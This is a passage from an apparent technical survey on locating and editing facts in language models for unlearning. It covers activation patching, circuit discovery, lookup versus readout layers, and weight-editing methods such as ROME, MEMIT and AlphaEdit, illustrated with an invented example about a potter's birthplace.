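2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that has an unknown name in place of Paulsen's. The two cities get equal scores, so the gap is 0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. The gap is now 3.

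The component recovers (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 75% of the effect. Repeating the third run for each component gives a percentage for each one. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) also measures the effect of a patch using the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores.

These percentages can add up to far more than 100%, so they are not each component's share of the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron repairs the answer completely, because its saved activation contains the results of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

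One can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the normal run. This tests whether the activation is *necessary* for the answer, whereas restoring an activation tests whether it is *sufficient* to bring the answer back. In the Nobel example, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so patching this way finds both.

Removing a component removes an output only if the model needs that component to produce it, and redundancy can make a component unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that become active when another head fails, and cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss. Suppose Paulsen's component adds 3 to the gap and has such a backup. Removing the component takes away 3, the backup restores 2.1, and the gap falls only from 4 to 3.1. The model would still answer "Tromsø", even though restoring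 this component alone had recovered 75% of the effect.

The result also depends on what differs between the prompts. Changing Paulsen's name finds components that distinguish her from other people. Changing "birthplace" to "workplace" would find components that select which fact about her to output. Neither comparison would find a component that only detects a request for a city, since both prompts in each comparison are requests for a city.

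*Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to locate facts, uses random noise instead of a second prompt. It adds the noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name at the model's input, then restores activations one at a time from the normal run. The results depend heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, and they generally prefer a carefully chosen second prompt.

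Because patching needs a separate run for each activation, it is slow in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once with a linear approximation:

change in gap ≈ (a_normal − a_corrupted) · ∇ₐ(gap)

Here a is a component's activation vector and ∇ₐ(gap) is the gradient of the gap with respect to it, computed in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all the network's components. If Paulsen's component has two activations, (2, 1) in the normal run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (1.2, 5), the estimated change is 2 × 1.2 + 0 × 5 = 2.4, or 60% of the effect instead of the true 75%. Errors can be much larger for an MLP neuron that is inactive in the corrupted run, because its gradient may be almost zero even though its normal activation would change the answer. DEPN's twenty gradients reduce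 the same kind of error but require more computation.

### Circuits, faithfulness and sparsity

Patching single components does not reveal how they work together. For *circuit discovery*, researchers treat the model as a graph G whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one component to another if the output of one forms part of the other's input. A *circuit* C is a small subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. Chen and colleagues write the search as

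minimize over C: average over the task's prompts x of D( p_G(y|x) ‖ p_C(y|x) ), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ s

Here p_G and p_C are the output probabilities of the full model and of the circuit, and D is a measure of the difference between them, such as KL divergence. To compute p_C, one can run the model with normal activations on the circuit's edges and corrupted ones on all others. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit's outputs match the full model's, and it rises as D falls. *Sparsity* is the share of the graph that the circuit omits, 1 − |C|/|G|, and s is the minimum sparsity allowed.

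The two conflict because removing edges usually removes some of the behaviour too. In the invented example below, the full model has 30,000 edges, and D counts all wrong cities as a single answer.

| Edges kept | Sparsity | Probability of "Tromsø" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 150 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.76 |

A sensible circuit size lies between the full model, which is perfectly faithful but doesn't help in deciding where to edit, and the smallest circuit, which is easy to inspect but no longer produces the answer. The size chosen determines which components look important. With s = 0.95, for instance, the search could keep at most 1,500 edges and would have to drop half of the 3,000-edge circuit.

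ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search with patching. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on one edge at a time with a corrupted one. If D rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The method needs a run for every edge, and the order of the tests can affect the result. Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with the gradient estimate. Edge pruning trains a mask over all the edges together, much as NeuMuter does for neurons, and sets a target for sparsity.

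A faithful circuit may still omit components that matter for unlearning. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually test only whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. If a backup outside the circuit can also produce "Tromsø", editing the circuit may not remove that answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also test whether a component needs all of its inputs, like an AND gate, or just one, like an OR gate. They find separate circuits for the forget set and the retain set to identify components that appear in both, which are possible conflicts.

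### Finding heads with random knockouts

Testing one component at a time is inefficient if only a few of them matter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switch off many attention heads at once, then work out which ones caused the damage. They use compressed sensing, a mathematical technique for recovering a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a small number of combined measurements.

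Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. To find the ones it needs for school mathematics, Bair and colleagues ran 100 evaluations, each on 100 questions from the GSM8K test. In each evaluation they switched off about 2% of the heads, or roughly 20, and recorded the accuracy. They chose the heads so that each was off about equally often, here about twice. They then fitted the equation

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where y lists the accuracies, β₀ is the accuracy with every head on, and Φ is a table of ones and zeros that marks which heads were off. The unknown x gives each head's effect, and ε is the remaining error. With 100 measurements and 1,024 unknowns, ordinary regression has no unique answer. They used Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values in x, which pushes most of them to zero. The five most negative values identify the heads to remove.

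The table compares this with two slower searches on the same model. A greedy search tests every remaining head, removes the most important one and repeats this five times. A single-pass search tests every head once and takes the top five. The figures are the percentage-point drops in each skill's score after removing the chosen heads.

| Skill | Greedy, about 5,120 evaluations | Single pass, 1,024 | Compressed sensing, 100–200 |
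|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

Across six models with 1 to 14 billion weights, removing the five mathematics heads lowered the mathematics score by 23 to 60 points. General performance fell by less than three points in every case. Removing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by about 6 points on average.

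The equation assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, but they don't when one head compensates for the loss of another. The lists of heads are also unstable. With 100 evaluations, the method's top five included on average only a third of the five that the single-pass search found. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads account for most of the effect, and removing those two lowered the mathematics score by 35 points. An earlier study had independently found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which is good evidence that the method can find the right heads.

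The search also found heads that many skills depend on. Removing one in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the model's mathematics score by 81 points and its general performance by 38, so Bair and colleagues excluded such heads. The remaining heads are necessary for a skill but do not form a circuit, because the model performed poorly when the researchers kept those heads and switched off most of the others.

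Knowledge was harder to locate than skills. On the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, removing the top five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered biology accuracy only from 72.5% to 72.0%. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced scores to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but largely preserved performance on other language tests. The head seems to have helped the models answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, so a researcher who tested only on WMDP would have mistaken the drop in scores for successful unlearning.

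## Editing where a fact is looked up or where it is read out

Some components supply a fact, while others, like the multiple-choice head in the smaller Llama models, seem only to help deliver the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) separate these two kinds of components and train only those that supply the fact. They argue that this edit still works when someone asks the question differently, while an edit to the components that deliver the answer often fails.

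### Two stages of factual recall

This account of recall comes largely from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with "Apple". For "Edith Paulsen's birthplace is the city of", the two stages would be:

1. **Lookup.** Early MLP layers add many facts about Paulsen to the vector at her name, such as "potter", "Norway" and "Tromsø".
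2. **Readout.** In later layers, attention heads at "of" select the city from that vector and copy it to the end of the sentence.

Geva and colleagues tested for lookup by applying the model's final matrix to the vector at the last token of a name and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers at that position cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

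In a test of readout, blocking the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68% of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the right answer as its top-scoring token. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, so the attention heads select a fact rather than pass along the most prominent one.

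Some facts are also stored at the readout stage, since in 30% of these readouts in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads extract facts about the subject regardless of the question, others raise the scores of all answers of the requested type, and a third kind does both.

In December 2023 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind described the process in more detail for one kind of fact, which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays, in the model Pythia 2.8B. Layers 0 and 1 gather the parts of the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, read it out. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 on with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the final matrix, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

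The model looked up the sport even when the prompt contained only the name. If the same holds for Paulsen, the vector at her name contains "Tromsø" even when the question is about her glazes.

### Why tracing the output favours readout

Guo and colleagues call causal tracing and attribution patching "output tracing" because both score a component by its effect on the final answer. Suppose five MLP layers each contribute a fifth of the signal for "Tromsø" at Paulsen's name, and one attention head copies all of it to the end of the sentence, where it raises the score for "Tromsø" 4 above the score for "Bergen". Corrupting one MLP layer lowers this gap by 0.8, while corrupting the head lowers it by 4. A method that selects the components with the largest effects would choose the head first, although the head may contain no information about Paulsen.

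Training the head could then stop the model from completing the sentence with "Tromsø", but the vector at her name would stay the same because nothing before the head had changed. If a multiple-choice question offers Bergen as option A and Tromsø as option B, the model must answer with a letter, and it may compare the options with that vector using other heads, which would still work. Editing the five MLP layers instead would remove the city from the vector, so no later component could read it from there.

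For 16 facts, the components the two methods selected only partly fit this argument. As Guo and colleagues predicted, attribution patching selected more of the weights in the readout MLP layers (60%) than in the lookup layers (9%). Causal tracing selected slightly more of the weights in the lookup layers (36%) than in the readout layers (30%), but for these facts it highlighted lookup layers in only one of their three models, Gemma-2-9B.

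The result also depends on the token examined. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) ran causal tracing on Llama models and found that the MLP effect at the last token of the subject's name often peaked in early layers. Output tracing can therefore find the lookup stage, but not reliably.

### How Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers

For the sports facts, Guo and colleagues trained probes at each layer to predict an athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated the MLP layers in those ranges as the lookup stage. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but they left these heads out because earlier work had attributed lookup mainly to MLP layers.

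Their second dataset, CounterFact, contains many kinds of facts, and the answers do not fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. For these they used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output for only one chosen receiver. Since a receiver's input is a running total of earlier outputs, the calculation is simple:

new input = normal input − a_normal + a_corrupted

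Here a is the output of the component under test, in the normal run and in the corrupted one. Only the chosen receiver gets the new input. Guo and colleagues did this in two rounds:

1. They took the model's final scores as the receiver. For each attention head and MLP layer, they corrupted only its direct contribution to those scores and measured how far the gap between the right and wrong answers changed. Components with a large effect formed the readout stage.
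2. They then took the readout components as receivers. They corrupted each MLP layer's contribution to those components and measured the same gap. MLP layers that changed it by more than 0.02 formed the lookup stage.

For Paulsen, the first round would find the head but not the five MLP layers. The model computes its final scores from the vector at "of", and what those layers add at her name can reach that vector only through attention. The second round would find all five layers. This procedure still measures an effect on the answer, but it counts only the part that passes through readout. It also requires judgement about the cut-offs, and Guo and colleagues describe their selection as manual.

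### What happened when they edited those layers

The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. In the main task, Guo and colleagues trained the model to name a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of them. In other tasks, they trained it to answer "golf" for every athlete in one sport, or to forget that sport. They also replaced the answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact facts that the model had answered correctly with false ones. The loss for these edits combined the ordinary training losses on the new answers, on the facts to be kept and on general text.

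They compared the lookup layers with components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching and at random, allowing the same number of trainable weights in each case. For two more baselines, they trained either all the MLP layers or the whole model.

With the original wording, the choice of components hardly mattered. In a tuning run on Gemma-7B with 16 CounterFact facts, training the lookup layers, the causal-tracing components or the whole model eliminated the old answers and gave at least 99.9% accuracy on the new ones. Accuracy on the other facts was 98.0% for the lookup layers, 98.2% for the causal-tracing components and 98.8% for the whole model.

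The difference was much larger on multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the three models, training the lookup layers beat the other methods by more than 40 percentage points at selecting the edited athletes' new sport. The next table shows results for a separate task, forgetting all the basketball players. "Multiple choice" is the share of questions on which the model still chose basketball from four sports, so lower is better. MMLU measures general knowledge.

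| Weights trained | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.980 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.611 |

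Both output-tracing methods failed badly on the multiple-choice questions, and causal tracing did no better than a random selection. But training the whole model reduced the score to 0.196, so most of the improvement over output tracing did not require finding the lookup layers. Training only those layers lowered the score further and harmed general knowledge less.

This task also lets a model score perfectly by never answering "basketball", because none of the retained athletes plays basketball. The edits to 16 or 64 athletes are better evidence, because every sport is still the right answer for many other athletes.

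On CounterFact, training the lookup layers gave the best multiple-choice results and usually the best results on reworded prompts. But when Guo and colleagues edited 64 facts in four batches, training random components worked better on reworded prompts. They also compared edits of equal size, made by setting selected weights to zero instead of training them. The lookup layers still did best on multiple choice, but they found no significant differences on reworded prompts or on similar facts that should have stayed the same.

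The relearning test retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy returned to as much as 63% after edits based on causal tracing, but only to about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so the lower figure probably means that many of the false answers survived retraining. Baselines that trained random components, all MLP layers or the whole model were also competitive with the lookup-layer edits. On CounterFact, none of the methods recovered more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish between them.

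Probes gave similar results. After edits based on output tracing, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. This follows partly from the design, since editing later layers cannot change the activations in earlier ones, but it confirms that the original sport was still available to other components. Probes identified the original sport least often, on average, after edits to the lookup layers, although training the whole model did about as well on Gemma-2-9B.

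Finally, Guo and colleagues tried to recover the old answers by optimizing a few artificial input vectors at the end of the prompt. This mostly failed, but on Gemma-2-9B it recovered over 60% of the athletes' sports after edits based on output tracing, compared with less than 40% after edits to the lookup layers or the whole model.

### Is it the role of a layer or its depth?

None of the baselines trained a block of early MLP layers chosen only for being early, so the experiments cannot show whether analyzing each layer's role was necessary.

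Two entries in a 2025 competition on removing sensitive content from language models suggest that the choice of layers affects unlearning, but they favored different layers. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) trained different groups of layers and got good results from the first six, where MLP layers mattered more than attention. Training every layer destroyed recall of the retain set. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) used the adaptive version of RMU. Middle layers gave the best balance of forgetting and retention, but the team chose later ones because they made it harder for attackers to tell which texts the model had trained on.

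*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports the clearest contrary result, from experiments that varied which layers were trained while keeping the unlearning loss fixed. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 5.80 for remaining knowledge and 2.90 for utility. Training layers 1 to 4 reduced the knowledge score only to 4.80 and lowered utility to 2.05. Training just two late layers reduced the knowledge score to 1.90 and left utility at 2.89.

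*ZeroUnlearn* reports the same problem. Causal tracing pointed to early MLP layers, but editing them seriously damaged the models' general abilities, so the method edits middle layers in Llama 3.1 and 3.2. This damage is unsurprising because all later layers depend on the early ones. Guo and colleagues avoided it in larger models, perhaps because they also trained on retained facts and general text.

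*KUDA* (2026) partly supports them. It found that unlearning worked much better in layers where the MLP had a strong causal effect than in layers where attention did. This also suggests that output tracing can be a useful guide if it treats MLP layers and attention separately.

The best depth may differ from one fact to another. *TULIP* trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the TOFU authors and another on only those to be retained. On its own, the second copy predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers. When the researchers replaced its vector at the last token with the first copy's vector, accuracy reached 100%. The earliest layer from which the replacement kept working varied widely between inputs. This is more informative than the 100% accuracy, which is expected near the end of the network because the vector there already amounts to a finished answer.

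*TULIP* therefore chooses a layer for each input. For forgetting 10% of the authors on Llama-3.1-8B, a statistical test comparing the edited model with a retrained one gave a p-value of 0.72, where higher is better. The best method with a fixed layer scored 0.16. On Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed-layer method scored higher, with 0.37 against 0.16 for *TULIP*. These results support acting before the answer is complete, but they don't show whether to edit lookup or readout, because the experiment replaced the vector at the last token, where attention heads may already have copied the fact from the name.

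A more direct test needs a model in which researchers know which weights hold the information. In one such test, *LACUNA* (2026) found that training mainly those weights made the information harder to recover.

### Other models and less direct questions

Lookup may not happen in MLP layers in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from four families. In most GPT models and Llama-3.1-8B, blocking early MLP layers caused the largest drop in factual information at the subject's name. In Llama-3.2-3B and most Qwen models, blocking early attention layers also caused a large drop in this information.

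Choe and colleagues' evidence on Qwen is mixed. In a different test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disabling the most influential attention layers reduced the measured effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for MLP layers. They think information bypassed the disabled attention layers. If they are right, an edit restricted to MLP layers could leave part of a fact in place.

Training can also change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with CLUE, tracked circuits during fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The attention parts of the circuits shifted much more than the MLP parts. The paper then compared training only a circuit found beforehand with training the same number of random components or the whole model. The two tasks were to forget hazardous biology and to forget induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern,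 which depends mainly on attention. Forget efficacy here is one minus accuracy on the task to be forgotten.

| Task | Weights trained | Forget efficacy | Retain utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Whole model | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Whole model | 0.873 | 0.324 |

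The circuit was slightly better than random components for biology and barely better for induction. Chen and colleagues identified their circuits by effects on the output, so this result does not directly test the lookup layers. But MLP layers are more stable, which suggests that a location found there before training will remain useful for longer.

Guo and colleagues tested only simple facts that link a named subject to one attribute. Indirect questions can make a model look up the same fact in a different part of the network. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked directly, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship.

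To see why, Zhang and colleagues examined the last token of such questions in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The unnamed country became prominent around layers 15 to 17, and the capital around layers 21 to 24. When they suppressed the country's name in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21, the capital became less likely. The model apparently identified the country first and then retrieved its capital in these deeper layers, which an edit to the early layers does not reach. Their method therefore edits both the early and the deeper layers.

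A question about the birthplace of "the potter who made the harbour mural" could still elicit "Tromsø" in the same way, even after a successful edit to the early layers. Someone searching for the components to edit would need to use such indirect questions too, because prompts that name Paulsen may never activate the deeper lookup.

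## Changing weights directly by linear algebra

Training is only one way to change a chosen layer. A weight matrix is a linear map, so one can specify the output it should give for a particular input and solve for the weight change that produces it. Researchers developed most of these methods to correct outdated facts, but the same calculation can replace "Tromsø" with another city or an uninformative answer.

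### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

An MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁x). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W₂, written here as W, as a store of facts. Its input σ(W₁x) is a *key* k, and its output is a *value* v = Wk. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads. At the last token of Edith Paulsen's name, the key identifies her and the value is the information the layer adds about her.

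To change the value for one key k* from Wk* to v*, one can add to W the matrix

ΔW = r·uᵀ, where r = v* − Wk* and uᵀk* = 1

The vector r is the correction, and u determines which inputs receive it. For k*, the new output is Wk* + r = v*. For any other key k, the output changes by r times the number uᵀk. The matrix ruᵀ has *rank one*, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector, r. Many vectors u satisfy uᵀk* = 1, but they have different effects on the outputs for other keys.

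Suppose keys have only two numbers and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let (1, 0) be Paulsen's key. Erasing its value means changing the output to (0, 0), so r = (−1, 0). The simplest choice is u = (1, 0), but this also changes the output for another Norwegian potter, whose key is (0.6, 0.8) and whose output should be preserved. Since uᵀk is 0.6 for that key, its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

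Meng and colleagues' method, *rank-one model editing* (ROME), chooses u to keep such changes small across ordinary text. Let the columns of K be a large sample of keys and let C = KKᵀ. The edit changes the outputs for these keys by a total squared amount of ‖r‖²·uᵀCu. To minimize this while keeping uᵀk* = 1, Cu must be a multiple of k*, which gives

u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks u along directions that many sampled keys share, so the edit relies more on directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

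Only this last step uses a formula. Meng and colleagues first estimate C from Wikipedia text and compute k* by averaging the key at the subject's name over 50 short random openings. They then use gradient descent, without changing any weights, to search for v*, an output of the layer that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing how it continues "Edith Paulsen is a".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using the CounterFact dataset. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training of one layer scored 87.9% on the other wordings but only 40.4% on the similar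 subjects.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." After an edit to Paulsen's birthplace, the model could therefore still output her name when asked which potter comes from Tromsø. A false replacement can also lead to further false statements. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model's output credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

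Anyone who has the weights may also be able to detect the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of a ROME update to identify the edited layer, and uses the edited matrix to identify the kind of fact changed. An investigator might learn that someone had changed a birthplace, even if the model no longer outputs the original one.

### Many facts at once

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits thousands of facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its calculation for one layer as follows. The columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, V₁ contains their new values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ contains the corrections. K₀ contains keys whose outputs should stay the same. MEMIT minimizes

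‖ΔW·K₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔW·K₀‖²

The first term measures how far the edited facts are from their new values, and the second measures the disturbance to the retained ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW(K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, and therefore

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so in practice K₀ comes from about 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia.

MEMIT fits the new value approximately, whereas ROME fits it exactly. For a single fact, with C = K₀K₀ᵀ, MEMIT's update equals ROME's multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. If the key k* is unlike most retained keys, s is large and the edit is almost complete. Much of the old value remains if k* points in a direction common among retained keys, because s is then small.

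Small errors can accumulate when edits are made in successive batches. Fang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Afterward, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in only 65.7% of cases. On similar subjects, the share of cases where it gave the correct answer the higher probability fell from 89.5% to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. MEMIT worked better on GPT-J, where 98.6% of the edits succeeded.

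### Protecting listed keys exactly

AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty on changing the retained keys' outputs with a constraint that the edit must lie in the *null space* of K₀, which here means the directions at right angles to every retained key. If u lies in that space, then uᵀk = 0 for every retained key k, so the edit cannot change that key's output.

In the two-dimensional example, the vectors perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8) are the multiples of (0.8, −0.6). The only multiple with uᵀ(1, 0) = 1 is (1, −0.75), so the edit adds (−1, 0)ᵀ(1, −0.75) to W. The table compares the outputs under each choice of u. The outputs for ROME are based on a sample that contains (0.6, 0.8) nine times and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each.

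| Edit | Output for (1, 0), to erase | Output for (0.6, 0.8), to keep | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Simplest, u = (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| ROME, u = (1, −0.64) | (0, 0) | (0.51, 0.8) | (0.64, 1) |
| Null space, u = (1, −0.75) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 1) |

The null-space edit erases the target and preserves the output for the retained key exactly. But it changes the output for the unlisted key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), although the simplest edit did not affect that output. The constraint protects only the outputs for listed keys. Listing (0, 1) would not help, because the retained keys would then span the whole plane and no suitable u would exist.

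Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but 100,000 retained keys can easily use all of them to some extent. Fang and colleagues therefore settle for an approximate null space. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions ranked by how much the retained keys use them, and discard every direction whose eigenvalue is above 0.01. From the remaining directions, the columns of Û, they build the projection matrix P = ÛÛᵀ, which removes the discarded part of any vector. The edit is then

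ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K_p contains the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the change. With this cut-off, the total squared change in the listed outputs is at most a hundredth of the squared size of the edit, where an exact null space would make it zero. The formula also shows when an edit is impossible. If a key lies entirely in the discarded directions, K₁ᵀP is zero and its value does not change.

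In the test with 2,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit raised the success rate from MEMIT's 65.7% to 98.9%. On similar subjects, the model preferred the correct answer 67.9% of the time after AlphaEdit, better than after MEMIT but more than 20 points below the original model. This drop may occur because the random sample of Wikipedia facts leaves out most of an edited fact's neighbors.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same figures for Llama 3, 99.3% and 69.0%. Their score for how well longer texts agreed with the edits was 3.4 instead of 32.4, and they found no explanation in the published code. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. They attribute the limit partly to computing the null space only once, from a fixed sample. Many successive edits also weakened general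 abilities and refusals of unsafe requests in models that were initially good at these.

AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer models either. On Llama 3.2 1B, Suresh and Hariharan measured a success rate of 91.7%, while the score on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

### Removing directions from the activations

Unlike ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which need a new value for every fact they change, a *projection edit* needs only activations from the forget set and the retain set. It removes the directions in which activations differ most between the two sets, so it suits forgetting a whole category, such as one class of images.

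The version that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyze works on the activations x at one layer:

1. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the retained activations. Rescale every activation to z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), so that retained data have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction.
2. Find the k directions in which the rescaled forget activations have the largest average squared size.
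3. Set the components of z along those directions to zero and undo the rescaling.

Without the first step, a direction in which all images vary widely could look important merely because its numbers are large. If Q is the matrix that carries out the zeroing, the new activation is

x′ = μ + Σ^(1/2)·Q·Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

This edit multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so one can build it into the layer's weights and bias without training.

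Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no other choice of k directions removes more of the forget data's rescaled signal. They also limit what a linear probe can find at the edited layer. The probe tries to predict whether an activation comes from the forget set, and R² is the fraction of the variation in that label that it explains. If π is the forget set's share of the data and d is the remaining distance between the two groups' rescaled averages, then

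R² ≤ πd² / (1 + πd²)

Suppose a tenth of the data belongs to the forget set. With a distance of 6, the bound is 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78. An edit that reduces the distance to 0.5 lowers the bound to about 0.02, and one that makes the averages equal lowers it to zero.

The theorem covers only the edited layer. In a test that removed the digit 3 from a small image classifier, the bound held at that layer, but the probe's R² rose from 0.014 there to 0.46 one layer later. Two groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. If forget activations lie at +a and −a and retained ones at 0, a linear probe cannot separate them, but a later layer can by computing each activation's distance from zero. Layers before the edit also keep their information, as the backdoor experiment showed.

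The second warning is that a forget set drawn at random from the training data has no direction of its own, so the edit removes directions that are only noise. If the forget set has at most k examples, the edit moves all of them to exactly the average retained activation, where they stand out from data the network has never seen. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried a random forget set on one classifier, the edit increased the classifier's distance from a retrained model from 0.0033 to 0.13.

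The proof also requires the exact covariance of the retained data. In practice, Bhattacharjee and colleagues add a small amount to the covariance for numerical stability, and those versions of the edit have no formal bound.

### Removing a class from an image classifier

Lee, Park and colleagues' *ESC* uses only the forget set, because a company that must remove someone's photographs may no longer be allowed to keep the other training images for comparison. It collects the forget set's activations just before the classifier's final layer and applies a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of those activations they account for. It then removes the top few percent of the directions. A variant called ESC-T removes only selected entries of each direction, using a mask trained until the network misclassifies the forget images.

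The next table gives their results for removing one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For the last column, they trained a new final layer on the edited activations and measured its accuracy on the removed class.

| Network | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes | Removed class, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
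| Retrained without the class | 0% | 96.9% | 41.3% |
| ESC | 9.5% | 96.5% | 8.5% |
| ESC-T | 0% | 97.2% | 29.5% |

Lee and colleagues treat the low score in the last column as a success because they want the network to be unable to use the class. Judged against the retrained network, ESC removes too much. The new final layer also received its input after the projection, but the earlier layers are unchanged, so someone with the weights could still identify the class from those layers' outputs.

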